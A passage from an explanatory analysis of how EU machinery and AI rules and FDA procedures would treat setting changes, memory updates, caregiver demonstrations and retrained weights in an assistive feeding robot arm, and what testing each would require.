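A user first raises the fork speed from 0.1 to 0.15 metres per second. The company planned for this change, so it isn't a substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation still forbids hazardous settings, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly the company must test the range of settings. Because speed and stopping distance interact, the company needs evidence for combinations of the two, or a rule in the code that excludes the dangerous combinations. The robot must also record the change.

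The robot next records that the user's mug has moved from the table to a shelf beside the user's head. Updating the memory is part of the product as sold, so this change is also planned. It is less clear whether a robot that rewrites its own memory is "partially self-evolving". If it is, the company has to meet the extra requirements on movement space, explanation and correction.

Tests at the table wouldn't be enough evidence, because reaching past someone's head is a new situation for the arm. The company would need trials with objects at the edges of the permitted space, out-of-date memory entries and similar-looking objects. It would also have to show that the code keeps the arm away from the user's head, whatever location is stored in memory.

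The third change is a new stored demonstration, in which a paid caregiver shows the robot another way to offer a drink. The company planned for new recordings in general, since it sold the arm with this feature, but it couldn't have assessed this particular one. The Regulation requires a risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. It doesn't specify how precisely the maker must foresee a motion, or whether a recording counts as a "setting" or a "rule".

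It is also unclear who would be responsible. If an authority decided that the recording was a substantial modification, the caregiver could take on the manufacturer's duties, because the exemption covers only non-professional users who modify their own machine. That would be harsh on someone who used the feature as the company intended.

RICL's robot pushed a plate in a way that none of its recordings showed, so reviewing the recording wouldn't be enough evidence. The company would need to test the network with many sets of demonstrations, including some that are clumsy or for the wrong task, and show that the limits on force, speed and working space hold with all of them. A trial with an empty cup, well away from the face, could then reveal problems with the caregiver's own recording.

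Finally, the company retrains the VLA and sends the new weights to every customer. This isn't a substantial modification if the company foresaw the update and included it in the original risk assessment. Even an unplanned update might not be one if it increased the risk without requiring new protection. This is a gap in the definition, because a network can become more dangerous in ways that no guard would fix.

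However the law classifies the update, the company needs a new set of clean trials, including trials of tasks that the update wasn't meant to affect. It also has to test the new network with the existing demonstrations and motion limits. If the updated weights also help perform a safety function, such as recognizing a face, a notified body may have to assess that function again.

If the arm were instead a medical device under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the exception for planned changes might not cover new weights that engineers train at the company and send out twice a year. Recital 128 describes systems that continue to learn by "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The FDA's procedure fits such updates better, because the maker can describe and test each release under the plan. The caregiver's demonstration would be harder to fit into a plan, because the maker doesn't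 control what the caregiver records.

### Do fixed weights make approval easier?

Fixed weights help most when the remaining changes are few and easy to describe. A company can test three fork speeds and include them in its original assessment, so a customer who later switches between them does nothing the company didn't foresee. The company can also argue more convincingly that a frozen network isn't self-evolving, although that argument would fail under Intertek's interpretation.

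But the FDA's procedure also lets a company plan for new weights. A company that retrains a food detector twice a year, with fixed tests and the same update for everyone, may find its changes easier to justify than a company whose robot has frozen weights but accepts any recording from any caregiver. Retraining separately for each customer would be much harder to justify.

A memory or an LLM can also affect safety even when no weights have changed. Under the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health, but not if it is used only for convenience or user assistance unrelated to safety. FEAST's LLM probably wouldn't qualify if every combination of its permitted settings is safe. CarryOn's planner, which decides whether to serve a food, could well qualify if the user had a nut allergy.

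If the robot reaches an LLM over the internet, the supplier can replace the model, so the maker may not control whether its weights stay fixed. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires the maker and supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. That provision doesn't oblige the supplier to keep an old model available, so the maker would have to negotiate this separately.

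No regulator or standards body appears to have stated whether a new memory entry, preference note or stored demonstration counts as a modification of a robot. The closest provision is the Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous changes to settings or rules, which depends on a change's effect, not where the software stores it. A cautious maker would therefore list every kind of stored information that can affect how the robot moves near a person or what it serves, set limits for each, and include them all in the risk assessment before the first sale.
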